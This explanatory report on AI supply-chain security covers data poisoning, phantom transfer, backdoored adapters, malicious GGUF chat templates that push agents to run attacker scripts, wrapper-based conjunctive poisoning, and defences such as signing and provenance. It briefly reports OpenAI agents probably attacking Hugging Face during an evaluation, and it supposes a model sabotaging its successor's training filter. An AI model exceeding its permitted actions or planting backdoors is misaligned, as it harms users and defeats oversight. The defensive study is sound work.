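A more important disagreement is whether the teacher and student must be related. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are required. The theorem does not establish this requirement. It shows that shared initial weights are enough for the student's first step to be in the teacher's direction, but it does not cover models that started with different weights.

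Tang and colleagues trained many student models on number lists under different settings. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the chosen animal more than any comparison student trained on neutral lists did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in the animal's probability, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
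| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Unrelated models can therefore pass on a preference, but the effect is usually much weaker. A few runs showed larger increases, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required prolonged training that made the student worse at language, which a developer would probably notice. All these models were small, and the traits were simple preferences.

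The gap narrowed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. Using an unrelated teacher therefore reduces the risk on average, but a developer cannot rely on it for a particular pair.

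### Phantom transfer

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, and few developers would buy them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic dataset, the 52,000 everyday requests in the Alpaca collection. They told a teacher model to answer briefly and to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, and any in which another model detected even slight favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers.

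Students from other model families still acquired the preference. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 after training on data from Gemma-3, a Google model. Each figure is the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite country", for which the model named the target. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

| Target | Random 10% of data removed | Filtered by a model told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
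|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filtering model was told the target and how the attack worked, but it flagged no more than 5.8% of any poisoned dataset, about the same rate at which such filters flag clean data. Paraphrasing did not reliably remove the preference, but it had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call it marginal. It cut the Stalin figure by three-quarters here, and in GPT-4.1 mini it cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%.

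Phantom transfer may work differently from subliminal learning, despite its origins. Ordinary answers can express an attitude in ways that numbers can't. The informed filter removed one answer from the pro-British data that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and another that listed bin liners. If models from different families have learned similar associations between such phrasing and Britain, they do not need a common ancestor for the preference to transfer. This explanation fits the finding that the attack was stronger with open-ended requests, which leave more room for tone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that transfer between different models is possible when the requests cover a broad range of subjects, which also fits. However, the preference survived the removal of the obvious cases, and nobody has identified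 the features that carry it.

The same summary mentions related work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who selected existing examples by how well they agreed with a prompted teacher instead of having the teacher write new ones. Tang and colleagues cite this work as further evidence of transfer between model families. It also suggests that the hidden signal need not come from machine-written text.

The strength of phantom transfer depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found instead that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. The difference is probably because a general preference has no trigger to set it apart from clean data. The main phantom transfer datasets were entirely poisoned, so a buyer could probably weaken the effect by mixing one into a much larger clean collection.

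The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which students mentioned Catholicism more often when the question referred to Reagan. This version survived the same filters. The reverse, meant to make students favour Reagan when asked about Catholicism, worked much worse, so an attacker cannot count on every combination of trigger and behaviour working. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice something wrong with the data, or whether the method could transmit a complex behaviour such as sabotaging code.

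### Lineage graphs

When someone discovers a compromised component, everyone who used it needs to know. A lineage graph, which links datasets and models by the operations that made one from another, would make this possible. Cesarano and Monperrus call a system traceable if anyone can list and verify all of a component's ancestors and descendants.

Few AI models come close to this, partly because they have so many parents. A merged model descends from every model in the merge, so a merge of four models that are each a merge of four has 16 grandparents. A distilled model descends from both its teacher and its own base model. A quantised file can depend on a sample of text used to decide which weights to round most carefully. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, existing standards for recording how software is built assume a single parent and a repeatable process, so they cannot represent most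 of these relationships.

Existing records of models' origins are poor. A model's page may name its base model, but this is only the uploader's claim. An earlier study of Hugging Face, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, found that information about origins was widely incomplete and rarely signed. A false label is worse than a missing one, which at least shows that something is unknown. For example, if a merge of three models lists only one, an investigator can be led to clear a model that should be a suspect. Companies also have reasons to disclose little, since a full account might reveal trade secrets, breach a data licence or expose them to lawsuits.

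Because LAION-5B contained abuse images, the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could do this systematically because no software linked the dataset to those models.

Even a perfect lineage graph would identify only the models that might have a fault, because merging or later training may have weakened it. A parent that passes every test may also have a dangerous descendant once somebody merges it or rounds its weights. Each descendant therefore needs its own tests, and Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 descendants.

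The software firm's coding agent shows how quickly a backdoor's origin can become hard to trace. Suppose the maker of its adapter had merged two older adapters, one for writing Python and one for reviewing code, and the second contained a backdoor that made the model write exploitable database code after a certain comment. The merge halved the malicious changes, but the backdoor still worked because the Python adapter had barely changed the same weights. The firm then attached the merged adapter to its 4-bit base model and trained it further on programming exercises. None of the exercises contained the comment, and the training weakened the backdoor without removing it.

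The firm then used the agent's solutions to several thousand tasks to train a smaller model for its engineers' laptops. If any of those tasks contained the comment, the solutions may include the vulnerable code, and the small model may have learned to write it. If none did, the small model is probably safe, particularly if it comes from a different model family than the agent and learned only from text, though the experiments on subliminal learning and phantom transfer make it hard to be certain.

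A year later, somebody discovers the backdoor and the hosting platform removes the code-review adapter. The firm searches its inventory and finds no match. The inventory accurately records the merged adapter the firm downloaded, but that adapter's page listed only the base model, not the two adapters that were merged. The laptop model is even harder to connect to the backdoor, because it shares no weights with the removed adapter and is linked to it only through the text of those solutions.

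## How compromise passes between software and models

An attacker can compromise a model by using ordinary malicious software to take over a computer where somebody trains or runs it. Whoever controls that computer can change the model's data, weights or instructions. Compromise can also spread from models to software, because a coding model with a hidden behaviour can write flawed code or run harmful commands.

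### Files that run code when somebody loads them

To save a model, a program turns the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, a step called *serialisation*. Python's built-in tool for this, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python follows as it loads the file. One kind of instruction calls a named function, so a pickle file can run commands on the user's computer before the user runs the model.

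PyTorch, the training framework, has long used pickle for its model files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files, discovered by the security firm ReversingLabs, that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either one. Both files were deliberately broken partway through, and the scanner reported the break but missed the dangerous calls before it, which Python would have run before reaching the break. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

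The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files contain a description of each block of weights followed by the numbers, with no instructions for the loading software to follow. PyTorch also has a restricted mode that refuses most function calls in a pickle file, and has used it by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

These protections cover only the weights. A repository may also include Python code for a model whose design the standard software doesn't support. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, whatever format the weights are in. Older versions of the company's datasets library ran loading scripts that came with a dataset. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on configuration files that trigger code during loading, without any change to the model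 file.

Sometimes the attacker asks the user to run the malicious code. On 7 May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a model released by OpenAI. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake repository copied the original's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The instructions told users to run the script themselves, so a safer file format would not have protected them.

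The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the platform's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. But HiddenLayer judged that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people downloaded the repository, and a worse one to how many ran the script. Popularity is also weak evidence of safety, since an attacker can fake it. Investigators later found six more repositories with a similar script.

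### From a training machine to the weights

Malicious code normally has the same permissions as the person who runs it. On a home computer, it may have access to passwords and browser sessions. On a training machine, it may also have access to datasets, training scripts, saved checkpoints and the secret keys for publishing models.

Suppose an engineer at the software firm opens a dataset of programming exercises, and a malicious script inside it runs. The attacker can now add a few hundred examples to the data for the next training run. In fine-tuning experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, that many were enough to install a backdoor. The attacker could instead edit the code that grades the model's attempts, or replace a finished checkpoint with a backdoored one before the firm signs it. Even if the firm then deleted the dataset and cleaned the machine, the model could still be compromised.

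Attackers have taken the first step of this route. In July 2026, they used a malicious dataset to begin an intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems. The company found no tampering with public models, but an intruder who could overwrite the platform's models might reach far more people than one who poisoned a single repository.

As far as anyone has reported, other attacks on AI software also did not reach the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* cites a 2022 case in which a compromised PyTorch dependency could steal SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that made the Ultralytics image-recognition software run cryptocurrency-mining code before a model loaded. These attackers wanted credentials or computing power. They might have been able to alter training data or weights on some of the machines they reached,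 but this is hypothetical.

### How a chat template changes a model's behaviour

An attacker can also change what a model does without touching its weights or its training. One way is to edit the chat template, the script that lays out each message for the model. If x is the user's message, T is the template and θ stands for the weights, the model draws its answer y from the probability distribution

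p_θ(y | T(x))

Replacing T with another template T′ changes the text the model reads, and so can change its answer, while θ stays exactly the same.

The new template can include a condition, such as one that adds a hidden instruction whenever a message contains a certain phrase and otherwise produces the normal text. This creates a backdoor through ordinary programming. Without the trigger, T′(x) equals T(x), so the model receives the same text as before and its accuracy can't fall, whereas backdoors in weights often cause small changes on ordinary inputs. However, a person can read a template and find the condition.

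GGUF files put the chat template and the weights in a single download. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most people who use these files have little visibility into the instructions their models receive. Pillar Security warned earlier that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online, so users need to inspect the template in the file they run.

### The hostile GGUF files of November 2026

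In late November 2026, attackers used this method on Hugging Face. In a first-hand report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform and finding five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The five repositories came from two accounts, which used different methods.

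One account published two models with a Windows program hidden after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. The models' templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, days after the upload, the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied that command into a terminal, it would unpack the hidden program, which could steal passwords and control the machine remotely. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files.

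The other account published three identical models for use in agents. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, their template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user didn't have to copy and paste anything, but the attack worked only if they had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün did not recover what the script would have installed.

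According to ThreatRoundup, loading any of these models did nothing harmful by itself. People who downloaded the first account's files before 26 November had the hidden program but no template to activate it, unless they later updated their copies. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore downloads, and the number of infected machines is unknown. The scan looked for hostile templates and hidden files, so it does not rule out backdoors in the weights of the remaining repositories.

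Published accounts disagree about when Hugging Face removed the files. ThreatRoundup, relying on Düzgün, says that all five were online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), dated 28 November, says that the platform had already disabled them. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026), by the Hong Kong reporter 黃, dates the removal to 29 November and gives a final count of 2,807 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) provides the best evidence, because the German site queried Hugging Face itself on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. The removal therefore took place between 27 and 29 November. If Faisal's date is right, the files were disabled by the 28th, and 29 November may only be when somebody checked.

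After one platform removed the malicious files, copies remained on people's own computers and on another model-sharing service, Ollama. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama still offered a file with the same hash as one of the malicious ones, and its page showed 173 downloads.

Safetensors would have prevented one part of this attack but not the other. The format doesn't allow extra data after the weights, as 黃 notes, but safetensors models still depend on a template stored in a separate file. The weights may also be malicious. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) showed in a laboratory that a safetensors model can be safe to load and still leak secrets when used in an agent.

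### Conjunctive Poisoning

A template runs before the model answers. Many applications also have a *wrapper*, a program that builds the prompt and then formats or edits the reply. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, tested whether an attacker could hide a change to the reply by splitting the condition that triggers it between the wrapper and a metadata file, so that neither looked suspicious alone.

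The wrapper contained a concealed marker, and the metadata contained two hashes. Each time the model replied, the wrapper checked whether a hash of the marker, calculated with a secret key, matched the first stored hash, and whether a hash of the wrapper's own text, ignoring comments and spacing, matched the second. It altered the reply only if both matched.

The researchers used harmless alterations, such as an added banner. They tested 15 models in 75 model-configuration combinations, and the condition worked as designed every time. On the five models in their main test, the alteration appeared in 91% to 100% of final outputs. It still appeared in 68% to 82% when they separately applied each of four defences, including scanners that examined the wrapper or the metadata. Accuracy on most standard tasks changed little, because scoring used only the answer extracted from the output, without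 the banner.

Testing 15 models makes the result look more general than it is, because the wrapper made its decision after the model had finished, so the choice of model hardly mattered. Signing the weights but not the wrapper or metadata should not have affected the attack, yet the alteration appeared 12 to 23 percentage points less often. The paper attributes such differences to how software displayed and interpreted the outputs, which may also partly explain the apparent effects of the other defences.

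The secret key is a more serious limitation. The published files do not contain it, so somebody must supply it on the machine where the application runs, which a stranger who only uploads a wrapper cannot do. The design is more realistic for a dishonest developer or contractor who has access to the customer's system and wants a change that other people cannot trigger and will struggle to find by reading one file at a time.

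### How widely people use flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how far suspect models spread after a scanner has identified them. They searched public code, packages and applications for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
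| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

These figures measure exposure. A reference in a repository may be old, or in a part of the program that nobody runs. A flag also does not always mean that somebody attacked the model. Many flags probably mark a risky format or operation in a legitimate model. The most frequently referenced flagged model is a tiny one from Hugging Face itself, which developers mainly use in automated tests. The flagged model with the most derivatives is YOLO11, from Ultralytics' own account.

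The 419 derivatives did not necessarily inherit malicious code. Such code in a pickle file does not usually pass through fine-tuning, because the library loads the weights, adjusts them and writes a new file. But a backdoor in the weights could pass into the derivative, as could any change made by malicious code that ran on the fine-tuner's machine. The database had flagged 43 of the derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of 24 models derived from one popular text classifier had switched to safetensors, though most of the 24 had never been scanned.

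To better assess actual risk, the researchers examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could pose a risk, and 553 of these matched the conditions for the flagged vulnerability. In 272 cases, the program used a function with no safeguard against unsafe pickle files. In another 261, it omitted or disabled an available safeguard. Some of the omissions may be harmless because recent versions of PyTorch use its restricted mode by default.

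None of the recurring code patterns checked the model's hash or publisher. When programs tested a condition before loading a model, they were usually choosing between models or checking whether a copy was already on the machine. Nguyen and colleagues state that not every case is exploitable. They analysed the programs without running them, so the study shows many opportunities for an attack but does not show that one succeeded.

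### When a model compromises software

A compromised coding model can put flaws in programs whose users never chose to use AI. If a software firm's agent runs on the model and writes a flaw into a payment program, everyone who installs that program gets the flaw.

How far the damage can spread depends on what the agent may do without permission. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides coding tools into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person approves each piece of code before it enters the project. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages, so a fault can affect the developer's machine or the server that builds the product. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished result, so a fault may reach shared systems before the review.

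Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a backdoor can make an agent run an attacker's command, as in the experiment with poisoned pretraining data, or send credentials to an outsider. The three agent models from November 2026 are the closest public case, but their hostile instruction was in the template, and their weights may have been ordinary.

An agent can also damage software without a planted instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. That would be a demonstrated case of models compromising software, although no outsider had secretly planted the behaviour.

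Flawed code is harder to recognise as sabotage than a hostile command, because uncompromised models also write so much of it. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built mainly through instructions to AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. A reviewer who finds a database query that an attacker could exploit will reasonably assume it is an ordinary mistake. If a backdoor in the model produced the flaw, fixing the query leaves the backdoor in place, and it may produce another.

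### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* is the best-known account of a tool that secretly corrupts what it builds. The tool was a compiler, a program that translates the source code programmers write into a file a computer can run. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a corrupt compiler that recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to the attacker. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added the code for both tricks.

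Let C(s) be the file that compiler C produces from source code s. Suppose s_A is the clean source code of a compiler and s_L is the source code of the login program. A corrupt compiler A′ then has these two properties:

A′(s_L) = a login program with a secret password

A′(s_A) = A′

The second property lets the attack persist after the attacker deletes the malicious source code, which is needed only to create the first corrupt compiler. An honest programmer can then read every line of s_A, find nothing wrong, compile it with the corrupt compiler and get another corrupt compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect somebody who builds it with untrusted tools.

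David A. Wheeler proposed a practical reply in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It uses a second compiler, T, from a different source:

1. Compile the clean source with the second compiler, which gives X = T(s_A).
2. Use X to compile the same source again, which gives Y = X(s_A).
3. Compare Y with the compiler under suspicion, bit for bit.

X will differ from the suspect compiler because T translates code in its own way. But X should produce the same output as a clean copy of A, because both come from the same source code. If the suspect is clean and produces the same file each time it compiles its own source, Y will match it exactly. If the suspect is A′, Y will still be clean and the comparison will fail. T only has to translate s_A correctly and contain no trick aimed at A, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to avoid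 detection. Wheeler later applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

### Whether a model could corrupt its successor

A backdoored coding model could in principle plant the same backdoor in its successor, as Thompson's compiler did. Its developer may train the next model on its solutions, or have it write the software that filters data and grades attempts. Some differences between models and compilers make this attack harder to carry out, while others make it harder to detect.

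Wheeler's method does not transfer to trained weights because it relies on honest compilation being repeatable, so that any difference is a warning. Large training runs are not repeatable, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Models also lack an equivalent of s_A, the source code that specifies what the program should do. Training data and scripts determine a model's behaviour, but nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading them.

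A model also has less complete influence over its successor than Thompson's compiler, which processes all of the next compiler's source code and copies its backdoor exactly. A model usually supplies only some of its successor's training data, and the backdoor may weaken each time. Suppose a developer trains each new agent on 4,000 solutions from the previous one, and 200 of the tasks contain the trigger. If the old agent's backdoor works 97% of the time, it produces 194 malicious solutions. In the shop experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 such samples produced a success rate of about 97%, so the new agent would probably inherit the backdoor at nearly full strength. But if clean fine-tuning had first reduced the old agent's rate to 20%, as it did in one model that Zhan and colleagues tested, the agent would produce only 40 malicious solutions, a number that had no effect in the shop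 experiment. The 160 normal solutions to tasks with the trigger would weaken the backdoor further.

This calculation combines results from different models and tasks, so it is only an illustration. It suggests that a backdoor passed on through data might die out or renew itself, depending on whether it stays above a threshold. In laboratory experiments, a student model has learned a backdoor from its teacher's output, which is a single step. A backdoor that renews itself over several generations of models is still hypothetical.

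The developer can also interrupt the cycle by using a different model to produce the data or review the code. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, but the models' independence is harder to establish. Two models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and preferences sometimes pass between unrelated models.

Thompson's compiler could recognise only the programs it was built to look for, but a capable model with a secret loyalty might recognise by itself that it was working on a training system. It might then choose a suitable change, such as adding a filter that quietly discards examples contradicting the hidden behaviour. No experiment described here has shown a model doing this.

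An engineer could at least find such a change, because it would be in the source code. Thompson's attack defeats source review because the source is clean and the fault is in the compiler. A coding model writes the source itself, so even an uncompromised compiler would carry over any flaw the model introduced. Wheeler's comparison would succeed even though the product was vulnerable. The firm would have to rely on somebody reading the filter and asking why it discards those examples.

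## What signatures, provenance records and rebuilds establish

Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a developer's training code, a customer still needs evidence that the released model came from that code. Supply-chain controls can provide it. The table lists these controls roughly from weakest to strongest, and the later ones generally depend less on the supplier's word.

| Control | What a successful check shows | Who or what must be trustworthy | What it leaves open |
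|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a published fingerprint | The source of the fingerprint | An attacker replaces both the file and the fingerprint |
| Signed manifest | A named signer approved this set of files | The signer, and the security of its key or account | The signer approves a bad model, or a file outside the manifest changes |
| Bill of materials | Somebody listed these components | Whoever compiled the list | Missing or false entries |
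| Signed build or training record | A named system vouches that it made this file from these inputs | That system and its operator | An intruder controls the system, or an input is poisoned |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran in a protected environment | The chip maker, and whoever approved the program | Flawed hardware, a bad program or a poisoned input |
| Proof of training | The weights result from a stated procedure and a fixed dataset | The proof system and its software | The dataset is poisoned |
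| Re-derivation | Repeating a transformation gives the same file | At least one honest person who repeats it | The source model is malicious |

### Hashes and signed manifests

A hash check detects a damaged download, and it detects a substituted file if the attacker could not also change the published hash. NVIDIA's serving software checks hashes automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the publisher's signature as a separate step that users do themselves.

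A model usually consists of several files, so a signature has to cover all of them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs the whole list.
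3. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. By default, the signing tool includes every file except those belonging to Git, the version-control system, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. The signature therefore covers a chat template, whether it is a separate file or part of a GGUF file. But the signer can exclude other files, and an example in the same documentation leaves out the README. Omitting it can be risky even though no software runs a README, because users may follow the instructions in it. The fake Privacy Filter repository spread malware through instructions that told people to run a script.

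A user can also weaken the check. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies the same format to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Strict verification fails if anyone has added a file since the signing, but users can set the tool to ignore unsigned files, which would let an attacker add a script without invalidating the signature. NVIDIA recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow additions.

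Publishers can sign with a secret key, or use Sigstore to avoid managing one. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that account. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log to which entries can only be added. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign a malicious model, but the log will contain an entry that the real owner did not make. Somebody has to check the log to notice that entry, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

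The user must also specify whose signature to accept, since anyone can sign a model. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific company address.

Some publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Sigstore's package page still labelled the signing tool an alpha release in October 2025. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks signatures when an organisation deploys models on a computing cluster. This automation is useful because the programs Nguyen and colleagues studied did not routinely check a model's hash or publisher.

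Earlier attempts at signing had little success. Hugging Face had long let uploaders sign their work with GPG, an older encryption program, but few did. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), suggests that managing the keys was too much trouble.

Google recommends signing a model as early as possible, which leaves less time for someone to alter it unnoticed. But Google says the guarantee holds only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

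### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. It is most useful after somebody discovers a fault in one of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Log4j, a logging library in which researchers found a serious vulnerability in 2021. Some programs contained it under as many as twelve layers of dependencies, so their owners did not know they had it.

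The CycloneDX and SPDX standards now have versions for AI that can list models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. The accuracy of such a list depends on the information used to compile it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each entry as declared by a supplier, inferred from other evidence, or unresolved. The software firm whose inventory named its merged adapter but not the two adapters inside it would at least have known that its search was incomplete if the entry had been marked "parents unresolved".

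A bill of materials is not necessarily stronger evidence than a signature. Sharif, in a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that both bill-of-materials standards record a model's ancestry without verifying it cryptographically. A supplier can sign its list, but the signature only proves who wrote it. The supplier may still have left out a dataset, by mistake or because it had no licence to use it.

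### Signed build and training records

A signed provenance record also describes how a file was made. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, defines a record that lists the finished file, the system that built it, and the build's settings and dependencies. A related framework, in-toto, lets each participant sign a statement about a step and lets the project's owner specify who may perform each step. A customer can then check, for example, that the authorised team filtered the data and that the training run used that team's output.

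Tan and colleagues propose records of this kind for language models. A record would identify:

- the datasets, with their hashes and the rules for sampling from them;
- the training code and configuration;
- the software environment;
- the learning rate, batch size, random seeds and other settings;
- the type of processor and its drivers;
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training log and the hash of the resulting model.

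The record contains the model's hash, so nobody can attach the record to a different model unnoticed. Tan and colleagues would store some details, such as the settings, only as hashes. A developer could keep them confidential and still prove to an auditor later which ones it had used.

The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends that developers record where each dataset came from, how many tokens it contributed and how they processed it, and that they cryptographically protect the proportions of the data mixture. It also recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage of training, which would detect changes made to the checkpoint while it was in storage between two teams.

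Even if a provenance record is complete and its signature is valid, a customer cannot tell whether the listed dataset was the right one without knowing which to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three ways to form expectations under SLSA: the producer can state them, the source code can contain them, or the customer can accept the first release and look for changes in later ones. The last method is easy to adopt, but if the first release was compromised, the customer will treat its record as normal.

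All these records are reliable only if the system that creates them is secure. An intruder who controls the training platform might add poisoned examples to the training data and have the platform sign a record that omits them. In ordinary software, an outsider could expose the false record by repeating the build, but large training runs are not repeatable.

Ordinary software projects already publish signed build records, but detailed training records for models are at an earlier stage. Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained through GitHub or Google's cloud. The OMS format has space for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues say they are working with the Coalition to add training data sources and hardware. In the form they describe, an OMS signature covers a model's files but not how the model was trained.

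### Protected hardware and proofs of training

Customers can rely less on the training platform's operator if the hardware provides evidence of what ran. Some processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, an area of memory that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the program that starts there and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot extract. A customer can then check that a particular program processed particular inputs, even on somebody else's machine.

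Hardware attestation shows that a program ran, but somebody must still decide whether the program is any good. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* makes this point about quantisation tools. The customer also has to trust the chip maker's design and keys.

The method is hard to apply to large models because the main processor usually checks the weights but a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the main processor can take several minutes. An attacker may also be able to alter the weights after the check, on their way to the GPU. The paper proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself. Existing hardware can do this faster hashing, but the design's hardware attestation depends on TDX Connect, a future Intel technology that extends the protected environment to the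 GPU.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust either the operator or the chip. A developer would first publish a *commitment* to its training data, which can be as simple as a hash of the whole dataset, c = H(D). This reveals nothing useful about a large private dataset, but the developer can't later substitute a different one. After training, the developer would prove a statement of this form:

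there is a dataset D such that H(D) = c and Train(W₀, D, s) = W

Here W₀ is the starting model, s contains the settings and random seeds, and W is the finished model. A *zero-knowledge proof* would convince a customer that the statement is true without revealing D.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) studies such proofs for fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining. It also describes research on proving that a dataset contained certain records, or had certain statistical properties, without publishing the data. A buyer might use such a proof to confirm that 80% of the training text came from an approved source, but a few hundred poisoned documents would hardly change that figure. The paper warns that verifying training means little without credible claims about the data. These methods are still being researched, and a customer choosing a large language model in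 2026 cannot expect a proof of its training.

### Rebuilding a quantised copy

Many of the steps after training are easier to repeat. If a publisher declares everything that went into a conversion, an outsider can repeat it and compare the files. This *re-derivation* can work well for ordinary software. Automated tests reproduce, bit for bit, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

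For models, re-derivation would fill an important gap left by signing. The software firm's coding agent runs on a 4-bit copy of the model, but the developer signed the full-precision weights. A signature from the account that made the copy would not show that whoever made it had rounded the weights honestly.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* measured how often outsiders could check this. The researchers treat quantisation as a function:

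Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

The quantised file Q depends on the full-precision weights W, a recipe θ that sets how many bits each part uses, and a calibration file C that indicates which weights need the most careful rounding. M is everything in the file besides weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the *build environment*, which includes the quantisation program's version, the compiler used to build that program, and the processor type.

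In August 2026, the researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the remaining 198, which came from 61 publishers, they checked the metadata at the start of one file for a record of the quantisation inputs. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantisation under the researchers' protocol.

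For 148 of the 198 repositories, the full-precision weights and any calibration file were public somewhere, although this count may mistakenly credit a fine-tuned model with its parent's weights. The count falls to 111 if the weights must be in the same repository. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, because the GGUF format has no field for it. The researchers then searched every model's web page. Nineteen pages named the release of llama.cpp, the program used for quantisation, but none named the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting that turned out to matter most.

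The result therefore measures what publishers record. To test whether the files could be reproduced, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories, all by one publisher that discloses more than most. They used an x86 machine and an arm64 Apple computer.

| Files | Rebuilt from the model pages alone | With two missing settings, x86 | With two missing settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
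| Four 4-bit files | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four 8-bit files | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All eight | 1 | 7 | 5 |

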